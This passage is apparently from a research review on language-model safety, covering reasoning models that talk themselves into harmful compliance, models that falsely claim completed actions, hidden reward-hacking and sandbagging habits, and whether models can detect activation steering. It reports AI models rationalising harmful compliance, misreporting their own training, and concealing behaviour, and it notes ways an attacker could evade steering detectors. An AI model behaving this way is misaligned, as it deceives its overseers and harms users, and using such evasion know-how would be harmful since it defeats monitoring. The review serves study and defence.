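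These shares are higher than Yong and Bach's mainly because Mao and colleagues use a broader definition. In 57 to 59% of their cases, the model decided that adding a warning would make the answer acceptable. In most of the others it invented a harmless purpose for the request, and in a few it used faulty logic. If the warning cases were not counted, self-jailbreaking would account for about 40% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers ($0.937 \times 0.43$), which is within Yong and Bach's range. In the warning cases, recognising harm did affect the model's behaviour, but the model added a disclaimer instead of refusing.

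Yong and Bach also tested whether the rationalisations cause compliance or merely accompany it. In 102 cases from s1.1-7B, a Qwen model trained on 1,000 reasoning problems, they regenerated each self-jailbreaking sentence until it no longer contained a rationalisation, keeping the earlier text the same. The original sentences lowered the internal signal of harmfulness by 2.9 units and raised a signal of compliance by 3.1. The replacements changed either signal by no more than 0.2. When the researchers raised the harmfulness signal again after a rationalisation, the model refused more often.

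So in this model, refusal depends partly on the harm signal, and the model's own reasoning weakens that signal. After Kabir and Tiganj's reinforcement learning, by contrast, models rated requests as highly harmful but complied anyway. The rationalisations also got other models to comply when Yong and Bach appended them to harmful requests, much as a persuasive user would, so they don't seem to depend on anything specific to the model that wrote them.

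### Repairing the reasoning

Yong and Bach retrained the models with 50 examples of reasoning about safety mixed into the original 1,000 problems. None of the examples contained a jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Test | s1.1-7B, without | Llama-8B, without | s1.1-7B, with | Llama-8B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, no attack | 80.2% | 81.7% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
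| Adaptive attack | 85.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Request put in the past tense | 88.6% | 89.4% | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Prefilled answer | 92.1% | 93.8% | 14.6% | 14.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 94.1% | 19.7% | 24.6% |

The safety examples did not reduce s1.1-7B's performance in maths and science. They restored most of its refusals, but attacks still succeeded about three or four times as often as plain requests did.

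The repaired model also kept rationalising. In about 37% of its safe responses, the chain of thought contained self-jailbreaking before the model refused. Its internal compliance signal was lower than before, and Yong and Bach conclude that the training made it less compliant and so better able to refuse despite its own arguments. Its refusals therefore improved even though its reasoning about requests was not always sound.

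Mao and colleagues compared two ways of repairing a model's reasoning. In one, they rewrote the steps in which the model justified complying, and trained it on the corrected version. In the other, they left those steps in place and trained the model to check its reasoning afterward. On Qwen3-32B, rewriting reduced the average attack success rate from 39.8% to 6.1%, and the self-check reduced it to 9.9%. On the 8B model, both methods brought it to about 11.5%. The self-check made the model much safer, but no safer than rewriting did.

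### When reasoning hides the damage

Reasoning can also protect a model from the effects of harmful training. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. One test measured how often the model declined resources or autonomy its task did not require. With reasoning off, the model trained on three-quarters harmful answers declined 30 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct answers. With reasoning on, the gap was about 1 point, too small to distinguish from noise.

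Even with reasoning on, the gap was 12 points when all the training answers were harmful, and the model refused 62% of harmful requests, down from 87% before any retraining. Kaplan recommends testing safety with reasoning both on and off, because people who deploy a model often shorten or disable its reasoning to save money.

Self-jailbreaking models seem to have the opposite problem, since earlier work that Yong and Bach cite found them much safer when forced not to think. This may be because training changed how these models reason, while Kaplan's training consisted of questions and answers and may have left the model's reasoning largely intact.

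Better judgement explains at most part of the protection. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of meaningless text, that text hid roughly half as much of the change as real reasoning did, although the estimate is uncertain. The same doubt applies to the safety-reflection prompt. To show that reflecting on safety helped, Kabir and Tiganj would need to compare the prompt with an equally long instruction about something else.

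### Claiming to do the impossible

Reinforcement learning that rewards compliance can also make a model accept requests it cannot fulfil. One of Kabir and Tiganj's models claimed to have completed an action in the outside world, though it had no means of doing so. The altered models also made up information about things that don't exist more often than the original models did.

To correct this, the researchers trained the model for 50 more steps, now rewarding it for admitting when it could not do what the user asked. They used 16 prompts involving unavailable tools, impossible actions, false premises and missing information. The table shows how often each model accepted an invented entity as real and how often it complied with harmful requests.

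| Model | Accepted invented entities | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 60.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 98.8% | 74.4% |
| Qwen, after correction | 78.8% | 73.6% |
| Llama, original | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 97.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama, after correction | 2.0% | 75.6% |

After the correction, Llama was better than the original model at rejecting invented entities, but it complied with more than three times as many harmful requests. Qwen improved less, and its compliance hardly changed. Training the models to recognise what they cannot do therefore did little to restore their refusal of harmful requests. The experiment began with models that had already lost their refusals, so it doesn't show whether the same training would help a model that still refuses them. The test also doesn't show whether the corrected Llama became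 more sceptical of real entities.

### How retrained models describe themselves

In Kabir and Tiganj's examples, asking retrained models whether they still refused harmful requests produced answers of little use to a developer. Most of the altered Qwen models rated themselves very likely to refuse. The Llama versions altered by reinforcement learning or by erasing the refusal direction answered that they were more likely to comply than a typical assistant, but so did the unaltered Llama. All three also rated themselves highly likely to refuse. When asked whether later training had changed them, the altered Llama models gave unsupported accounts of harmless training. These are single answers to a few questions, so they don't establish how often such errors occur.

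Other retrained models have described themselves more accurately. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model harmful in many unrelated situations. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, models with higher measured harmfulness tended to rate themselves as more misaligned (a rank correlation of 0.79).

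The self-ratings were least reliable after the repair. On scales from 0 to 1, the trivia-trained models averaged 0.71 for harmfulness and 0.62 for self-rated misalignment. Retraining reduced their harmfulness to 0.43, still far above the original 0.07, but their self-ratings dropped to 0.14. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated the repair's success.

The subject of the harmful training material also matters. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of harmful material, then gave it descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. The harm column shows the share of questions for which at least one of ten answers was clearly harmful.

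| Training material | Gave harmful answers | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky finance, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Llama-3.1-70B showed the same split, though less sharply. The models that chose the aligned description still rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original Qwen rated itself (0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04). Weckauff and colleagues also point out that a model that has learned to play a malicious character may describe itself as malicious because the character would, without any privileged access to its own states.

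Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, likewise found that models' awareness of their trained behaviour is domain-specific. This awareness was also easy to induce, which suggests developers could train models to give better self-reports.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, did this with a small add-on to a model's weights. They gave known habits to hundreds of copies of a model, then trained the add-on to make each copy describe its own habit. Without the add-on, Qwen3 models of all sizes described their habits correctly less than 10% of the time. With it, the rate on copies not used in its training was 37.7% for the smallest model and 77.3% for the largest.

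The add-on also helped with models that had learned to hide their behaviour. One such model had 52 habits that exploited flaws in the system scoring its answers. It reported 2 of them unaided and 16 with the add-on, but never the underlying aim of getting high scores. In another test, nine models refused harmful requests in plain text but answered them in cipher. The add-on's reports, summarised as five guesses per model, mentioned the loss of refusals in 57.8% of attempts but never the cipher.

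These tests used models deliberately trained to show the behaviour, but more often a model loses some of its refusals as a side effect of ordinary retraining. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 retrained models from a public website and measured how retraining had changed each model's compliance with harmful requests. They then trained add-ons to report whether a model had become safer or riskier, and this ability carried over to new models and new categories of harm.

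Trained self-reports can also include invented details. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that models often described their general behaviour correctly but made up what triggered it, such as being greeted in Spanish. With Shenoy and colleagues' add-on, two models that deliberately underperformed reported doing so in 33.0% of responses, but models with other hidden habits falsely reported it in 15.8%. A single such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming.

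## Noticing a change made to the model's activations

Retraining alters a model permanently, but someone with access to its activations can also steer it for a single conversation. Some models can report that they have been steered, though unreliably and mostly when asked. This ability seems to conflict with refusal. When researchers suppressed the refusal direction in several open models, most of the models became much better at reporting steering that had really taken place.

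### Concept injection

Lindsey tested Claude models with a method called concept injection. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words.

Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on some trials. Lindsey asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. From the question onward, Lindsey added the vector to the residual stream at one layer, except in control trials.

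A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, said it noticed something, and named the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote the out-of-place word "amphitheaters" in the next sentence, and only then changed its answer. It could have identified the concept by reading its own output rather than by detecting the change to its activations.

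Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best strength and about two thirds of the way through the layers. No production model reported an injected thought in 100 control trials, though the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. In some failed trials, the concept clearly affected the answer. For example, with "ocean" injected, the model answered that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed".

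The success rate also depended on the question and the vector. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. Random vectors were harder to notice than concept vectors, and the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials even when they were as large as a strong concept vector. A model like this would be poor at detecting tampering, because nobody would normally ask it the right question and an attacker wouldn't have to use a vector for a familiar concept.

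### A circuit that answers "no" by default

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Google's open model Gemma 3 27B detects concepts injected into its activations. They injected 500 concepts, 100 times each. The model reported an injected thought in 38% of trials on average, with rates ranging from 0% for "silk" to 100% for "garlic".

The researchers broke the computation after the injection into features and found two groups that mattered. One group, the evidence carriers, numbers in the hundreds of thousands and appears mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each evidence carrier responds to injections in a particular direction, and responds more when the injection is stronger. Some track a subject, such as geology when the injected concept is "granite", and others track interjections, such as expressions of surprise.

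Gates in later layers promote the answer "No" and are most active without an injection. An injection activates evidence carriers, which suppress the gates, and if the suppression is strong enough, the model can answer "Yes". Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and familiar names switch that default off.

Macar and colleagues tested this account by changing the features directly. When they returned the main gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gate values into a run without an injection, the model falsely reported a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. Removing only a few of them barely changed how often the model reported a thought, so the evidence seems to be spread over many features.

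The control trials may make the circuit look more dependable than it is. The false positive rate of 0% holds for trials numbered 1 to 10 in the prompt. Labeling the same question "Trial 30" reliably made the model report an injected thought about apples.

### Where the ability comes from

Before chat training, Gemma could not detect injections. It reported a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one. The gates' characteristic response was also much weaker.

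To find out which stage of training makes the difference, Macar and colleagues used OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish a version from every stage. Detection first exceeded false positives after direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, the model sees a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt. With $\pi$ for the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for those of a frozen copy, the loss is

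$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the frozen copy does.

The researchers then applied different kinds of training to the version of OLMo that had only learned by imitation. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points.

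| Further training | Detection minus false positives |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO, preferences shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| DPO, preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| DPO without the safety examples | +11.5 |
| DPO on the safety examples alone | +3.8 |

OLMo could detect an injection only after training on comparisons, but their subject hardly mattered. Examples about safety were neither necessary nor especially useful, so the ability does not come from training a model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers did not find out why comparisons have this effect.

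### How refusal training affects the answer

Macar and colleagues suspected that refusal training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that these denials hide true detections. They tested this by suppressing Gemma's refusal direction and repeating the experiment. They used a weaker injection because stronger ones made the altered model incoherent.

| Gemma 3 27B | Original | Refusal direction suppressed |
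|---|---|---|
| Reported a thought when there was one | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reported it and named the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reported a thought when there was none | 0% | 7.3% |

They found gains in four other open models too, although OLMo's average gain at this strength was negligible. Suppressing a random direction of the same size generally did not help.

These figures fit the idea that the model already had the information and that suppressing the refusal direction only made it more likely to report it. With the direction suppressed, Gemma's $d'$ was about 1.8. The original model's $d'$ has no finite value because that model produced no false positives. But if its true false positive rate was 0.12%, its $d'$ was also 1.8. Suppression would then have made Gemma more likely to say yes, but no better at separating altered trials from unaltered ones.

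It is less certain that a habit of denying inner states had kept Gemma from reporting changes to its activations. Zhao and colleagues' experiments on other models suggest that the refusal direction makes words that usually begin a refusal more likely, including "No". Suppressing the direction might therefore make any answer that starts with "No" less likely.

A second experiment better supports Macar and colleagues' explanation. They trained five models on about 1,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer attributed some functional counterpart of feelings to the model and the rejected one denied it. Detection improved in all five, and false positives stayed near zero. Training on pairs that favoured an emotional tone greatly increased false positives, while pairs that favoured hedging had no effect. So what the models learned to say about themselves mattered more than the style in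 which they said it. Denying inner states seems to share part of its mechanism with declining harmful requests, though the two behaviours are different.

Lindsey saw a similar pattern in unreleased Claude models trained to avoid refusals. Some older production models were reluctant to take part, and their unreleased versions did better. But some of the unreleased models also had many false positives, so refusal training may suppress false reports along with true ones.

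A denial from a model with ordinary refusal training is therefore weak evidence that nobody has altered it. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection. If the original Gemma answers "no", the probability that there was one is still

$$\frac{0.892}{0.892 + 1} \approx 47\%$$

With the refusal direction suppressed, the probability after a "no" is about 28%. A "yes" from the original model is much more informative than a "no", but the model rarely answers "yes".

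The control trials with the suppressed direction also matter for safety. The researchers injected no concept in these trials, but they altered the model's activations throughout by suppressing the direction it uses to refuse. The model reported nothing in 92.7% of them. "No" was a correct answer because the question was about injected thoughts. However, a developer could not have relied on that question to find out that someone had disabled the model's refusals.

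There may be ways to improve reports without weakening refusal. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations on every trial. It raised detection by 75 percentage points on 100 concepts not used to train the vector, with no false positives. They recommend checking refusal rates on harmful requests before relying on such methods. This seems wise, since Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that training a model to detect steering weakened its refusal.

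### Is the model just saying "yes"?

Hahami and colleagues found that steering made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to say "Yes" to any question, so its reports of injected thoughts were not evidence that it had noticed them. This bias does not explain the results in Claude, because Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often when Lindsey injected the same concepts during unrelated questions whose answer was plainly no.

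Macar and colleagues used pairs of concepts to test whether a single direction in Gemma's activations produced every "Yes". If it did, pushing the model from concept A towards concept B might trigger a report, but pushing it from B towards A could not. For concepts that the model usually detected, both pushes triggered a report in 23.3% of pairs. A single direction explains part of the variation between concepts, but it cannot be the whole mechanism.

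*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports that, at many layers of Qwen3-235B, an injection made the model as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at the layers where it reported injections in itself more often than in another model, it said in up to 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. The model's detection rates should be compared with these figures as well as with the zero false positives in 30 unsteered trials.

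Another way to avoid the problem is to ask where the change is instead of whether there is one. Hahami and colleagues changed the model's activations on one of several numbered sentences and asked the model which one. A general push towards "Yes" cannot help it answer that question. With five sentences, Llama 8B reached about 88% accuracy at the best layer and strength, where guessing would give 20%. In a version with ten sentences, its accuracy averaged 16.8% over all the settings, where guessing would give 10%.

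Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked Qwen, Llama and Gemma models at which of ten tokens their activations had been changed, and let them answer "none". Some attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, influence whether the model reports a change at all. One or two other heads, in a later layer, help to choose the position. When the researchers redirected those later heads to a different position, that position became the most common answer.

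This is strong evidence that the reports depend on the models' activations, but the models also gave false positives. Across six ways of labelling the positions, Gemma named a position in 12% of runs without an injection, Qwen in 11% and Llama in 37%. The accuracy figures of 44 to 66% are also for concepts that the researchers had picked because the models located them well.

A model may need little self-knowledge to find the altered sentence. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to find it from the activations of OLMo 3 32B. Early in the model's training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of the model's basic training, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

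The classifier even worked somewhat on networks with random weights. With a very strong injection, it found the altered sentence 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later, compared with 11% by chance. Evidently, the architecture can carry information about a large change to the activations forward to later tokens without any training.

OLMo 3 could find the altered sentence without any chat training, whereas the related OLMo-3.1 could not reliably say whether a change had been made until after DPO. Rubin and colleagues point out that these are different tasks. Perhaps the trace forms first, and preference training later teaches the model when to answer "no". That would fit the weak gates in Gemma's base model, but no experiment has tracked both abilities through training under the same conditions.

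### What the model detects

Models often notice an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Qwen3-235B reported up to 53.9% of injections at its best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. Wrong guesses were generally common, concrete and pleasant words unrelated to the injected concept. If the model had partly recognized the concept, its wrong guesses should have been closer in meaning to it.

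The study also put the injected concept in the model's earlier reply, so that the model acknowledged the instructions with "Bread" instead of "Ok". This edit improved the model's ability to name the concept more than its ability to notice the injection. The two abilities therefore seem to rely on different mechanisms, which agrees with what Macar and colleagues found in Gemma.

Results from a smaller Qwen model suggest the opposite. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to choose the injected concept from a list of nine. Measured from its activations, the model's choice was correct 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Prompts that improved detection also improved identification (r = 0.68), although this did not hold in two larger models. Steering a model towards a concept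 makes it more likely to mention that concept, so it can name the concept correctly without recognising an intervention.

Singh and colleagues question whether even successful detection is introspection. As the first section described, four open models often confused an unusual prompt with an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect something odd but don't necessarily represent that someone has altered their activations. They compare this to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold, which could be accurate without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

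Zou and colleagues draw a different conclusion. They consider noticing an internally caused oddity a form of introspection if the report depends on the internal state and doesn't just put the injected concept into words. Much of this dispute is about how strictly to define "introspection". Both sides accept that some reports depend on altered activations.

Detecting anything unusual might even help a model refuse more reliably than detecting only steering, because most attackers can change the prompt but not the activations. But many unusual prompts are harmless, so the models would need to distinguish a strange story from a jailbreak. None of these experiments tested whether they can.

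### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model can answer "no" when asked about an injection even though its activations carry a strong signal of it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into their Qwen model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then asked about the injection. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into the word the model would choose if it stopped there. The signal for "yes" appeared around layer 48 of 64, peaked near layer 60 and weakened sharply in the last two or three layers. When the prompt simply asked whether someone had injected a concept, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one.

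When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect a change to its activations, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, with a false positive rate of 0.8%. Prompting can therefore reveal some of the hidden signal, but it isn't dependable, because the same document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. In the Qwen model, a vaguely worded question preceded by meaningless filler text worked better than the explanation.

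Some injected states change a model's behavior without the model reporting them. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. Under this direction, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in 80 to 83% of trials, compared with 16 to 29% under the sadness direction. The pain direction clearly affected the model's choices, though the experiment doesn't show that the model felt pain.

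Ferrara added the pain direction to a model's activations during a neutral task, then asked the model what had changed and offered five possible answers. Ferrara also showed the model the same conversation without the direction, to measure how much it could infer from its altered words alone. Qwen2.5-32B named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials. Two smaller models almost never named it more often with the direction than they did from the conversation alone. Keeping the direction active during the question made little difference.

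The information was available when the models answered, since a classifier could separate pain from sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy using their activations at that point. A small add-on trained to report the state was correct on every held-out task in the smaller models, but it transferred poorly to states it wasn't trained on.

This experiment also limits Macar and colleagues' explanation. Trained denial may hide some detections, but removing it does not always produce an accurate report. With an add-on that removed its trained denials of feeling, Qwen2.5-7B tended to report a non-emotional push instead of naming the state, even in trials where there was no push. However, the experiments differ in their models and questions, and naming a particular emotion is harder than reporting that something has changed.

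### Training a model to report its activations

If the information is present, training might teach a model to use it. Hahami and colleagues trained Llama models on examples in which they had altered one of ten sentences. The 1B model's average accuracy at finding the altered sentence rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, while the 8B model's rose only from 16.8% to 28.3%.

Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill transferred to judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Training raised the 1B model's average accuracy on this task from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would give 50%. At its best setting, the model reached 100%, compared with 49.9% before training. The skill did transfer, but how well depended heavily on where and how strongly the researchers altered the activations.

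Training can also produce accurate reports that do not depend on the state they describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues trained models to report the activity of a single neuron in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026). If a neuron usually responds to French, a model can estimate the neuron's activity from the language of the text. The report will usually be right, but it will not change if someone alters the neuron but not the text. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass.

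They tested for it by replacing the neuron's value while the model ran. After ordinary training, reports closely matched natural activity but often failed to follow the replaced values, especially for neurons in late layers. The researchers then included replaced values in the training itself:

$$L = w\,L_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{replaced}} + \beta\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first two terms penalise wrong reports of natural and replaced values, $w$ sets the balance between them, and the last term limits changes to the model's ordinary predictions. This training removed most of the bypass and made reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. These improvements did not extend to neurons or layers outside the training examples. A developer who used this training to make a model report tampering would have to anticipate where the tampering might happen.

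### Reading activations from outside

Models often report much less than an outside tool can read from their activations. In Ferrara's experiment, the classifier was almost perfect, but the models reported almost nothing. The gap was smaller for OLMo at the most favourable setting, but the model's accuracy dropped from 89.6% to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues altered a later layer.

A classifier can detect only the states its developers have thought to look for. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are less restricted because they translate activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description must contain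 more information about the activation. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which Opus 4.6's activations indicated that it believed it was being tested, although it hadn't said so.

The model that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the one it reads, so with the right training a model can evidently describe much more of its activations than it does when simply asked. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

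Models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, which increases the need for outside tools. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that developers may catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, so it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

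## Whether noticing steering helps a model resist it

A model that reports steering warns its developers. It would be more useful if the model also behaved as it would have without the steering, but neither of the two main studies shows that noticing steering makes a model do this. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to detect steering and found them easier to steer afterwards, but their study can't separate the effects of detection from those of retraining. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied a model that sometimes overcame steering halfway through an answer. They found that it could have noticed the problem just by reading its own words, and they didn't use harmful requests.

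### Training models to detect steering

Models without special training, such as the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied, do not reliably report when they are being steered. Fonseca Rivera and Africa wanted to make this ability, which they call steering awareness, reliable. They computed vectors for 500 concepts in seven open chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, much as Lindsey had. They added each vector at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the layers, at six strengths from 0.5 to 16.

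The detection examples came in four kinds:

- In 50%, the researchers added a concept vector and the model had to name the concept.
- In 25%, they added a vector for one concept while the prompt suggested another.
- In 12.5%, they added a random vector of the same size, and the right answer was that there was no injected thought.
- In 12.5%, they added nothing.

To preserve the models' other abilities, they mixed in an equal number of examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, for a total of 13,656 examples. The training changed only a small add-on to each model's weights.

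Before training, no model reported more than 8.1% of injections. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-32B reported 95.5% of injections of concepts it hadn't seen in training, and named the right concept in 71.2% of trials. Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B did much worse, at 43% and 50%. No model reported an injection in the 125 trials without one, but that result is compatible with a false positive rate of about 2%. In a separate test at the same layer and position, Gemma 2 9B reported an injection in 5% of trials without one. The main test asked the question that appeared most often in training, so it is the most favourable case.

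### Why the detector misses unfamiliar directions

Fonseca Rivera and Africa use a simple statistical model to explain why a network could learn this. Suppose that activations vary from prompt to prompt along a bell curve, and that the matrix $\Sigma$ records how much they vary in each direction. Steering adds a vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$. For a detector that knows $v$ and knows what the activations should have been, the signal-to-noise ratio is

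$$\text{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

The ratio grows with the strength of the steering, and it is larger when $v$ points in a direction in which activations rarely vary. The ratio is also the $d'$ of the best possible detector. At a 1% false positive rate, that detector catches about 9% of injections when the ratio is 1, 37% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 4. Detection should therefore rise steeply with strength, as it did in Gemma, from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

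But the detector needs a template for $v$, because it works by comparing the change in the activations with that template. A change unrelated to the template barely registers, however large it is. To find out which templates training had produced, the researchers computed concept vectors in other ways and scaled them all to the same size. The table shows some of the results.

| Method of computing the vector | Cosine similarity to training vectors | Detected |
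|---|---|---|
| Same method as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Geometric median | 0.94 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the models learned to detect a family of directions, not anomalies in general. For random directions, this is partly a result of the training, which rewarded models for answering "no" when a random vector had been added, even though that is also a real alteration.

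An attacker could evade this detector by computing the vector with a different method. Ordinary text can also hide an injection. When the prompt focused on a concept other than the injected one, the share of correct reports fell to 70%. In one example, the researchers injected "dog" after a passage praising cats, and the model reported no anomalies.

### Steering towards wrong answers

To test resistance, the researchers took 150 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and paired each right answer with a plausible wrong one. They steered five of the models towards the wrong answers at strengths from 4 to 32. The table shows how often the models gave the intended wrong answer.

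| Model | Original | After detection training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Steering succeeded more often in all five detection-trained models than in the originals, by 4 to 25 percentage points. But the comparison is biased in favor of the original models, because strong steering often made them produce garbled text, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen2.5-32B's responses were incoherent, while the detection-trained models stayed fluent.

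Suppose steering makes the original model give the intended wrong answer in 20% of trials and garbled text in 55%. The wrong answer then makes up 44% of its readable responses. A trained model that always answers readably and gives the wrong answer in 40% of trials would look twice as easy to steer when measured across all trials, even though a smaller share of its readable responses is wrong. Fonseca Rivera and Africa report the garbling rate for only one model at one strength, so it isn't clear how much of the gap garbling explains.

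The researchers also computed a separate set of vectors for each of a model's two versions, using that version's activations. They matched only the vectors' size, so the trained versions may have had more effective vectors.

Gemma, which had the largest increase, was also damaged the most by its training. Its score on grade-school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%. A model this damaged may be easy to push away from a right answer for reasons unrelated to detection. When the researchers scaled Gemma's add-on down to 70% of its full effect, the model still detected 77% of injections and its maths score recovered to 66.5%. They don't report a resistance test at that setting, but if this version resisted wrong answers as well as the original did, the damage would be the more likely cause of the increase.

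### Steering towards harmful compliance

The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-32B on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, using a vector computed from 50 pairs of prompts that contrasted complying with refusing. Both versions of the model received the same vector this time. The last column subtracts the 22-point gap that existed without steering.

| Strength | Original complied | Detection-trained complied | Gap | Gap beyond the first 22 points |
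|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1% | 23% | 22 | 0 |
| 4 | 2% | 34% | 32 | 10 |
| 8 | 4% | 37% | 33 | 11 |
| 16 | 13% | 49% | 36 | 14 |
| 32 | 19% | 55% | 36 | 14 |

Under steering, the detection-trained model complied 32 to 36 points more often than the original. A failure to resist steering can't explain most of that gap, because the gap was already 22 points without steering.

The remaining 10 to 14 points aren't evidence of greater susceptibility either. Suppose each request pulls the model towards compliance, the strengths of these pulls follow a bell curve, and the model complies when the pull passes a threshold. The detection-trained model starts closer to the threshold, so the same push from steering tips more requests over it. The size of the push can be measured by the change in $z$, the function used in the formula for $d'$. By this measure, steering at strength 32 moved the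 original model further. The original model went from $z(0.01) \approx -2.3$ to $z(0.19) \approx -0.9$, a shift of about 1.4, while the detection-trained model went from $z(0.23) \approx -0.7$ to $z(0.55) \approx 0.1$, a shift of about 0.9.

That comparison is fragile because the original model's compliance rate without steering is based on a single compliant answer. If the true rate were 5%, the model's shift would be only about 0.8. The data don't show whether detection training made the model more susceptible to steering, less susceptible, or neither.

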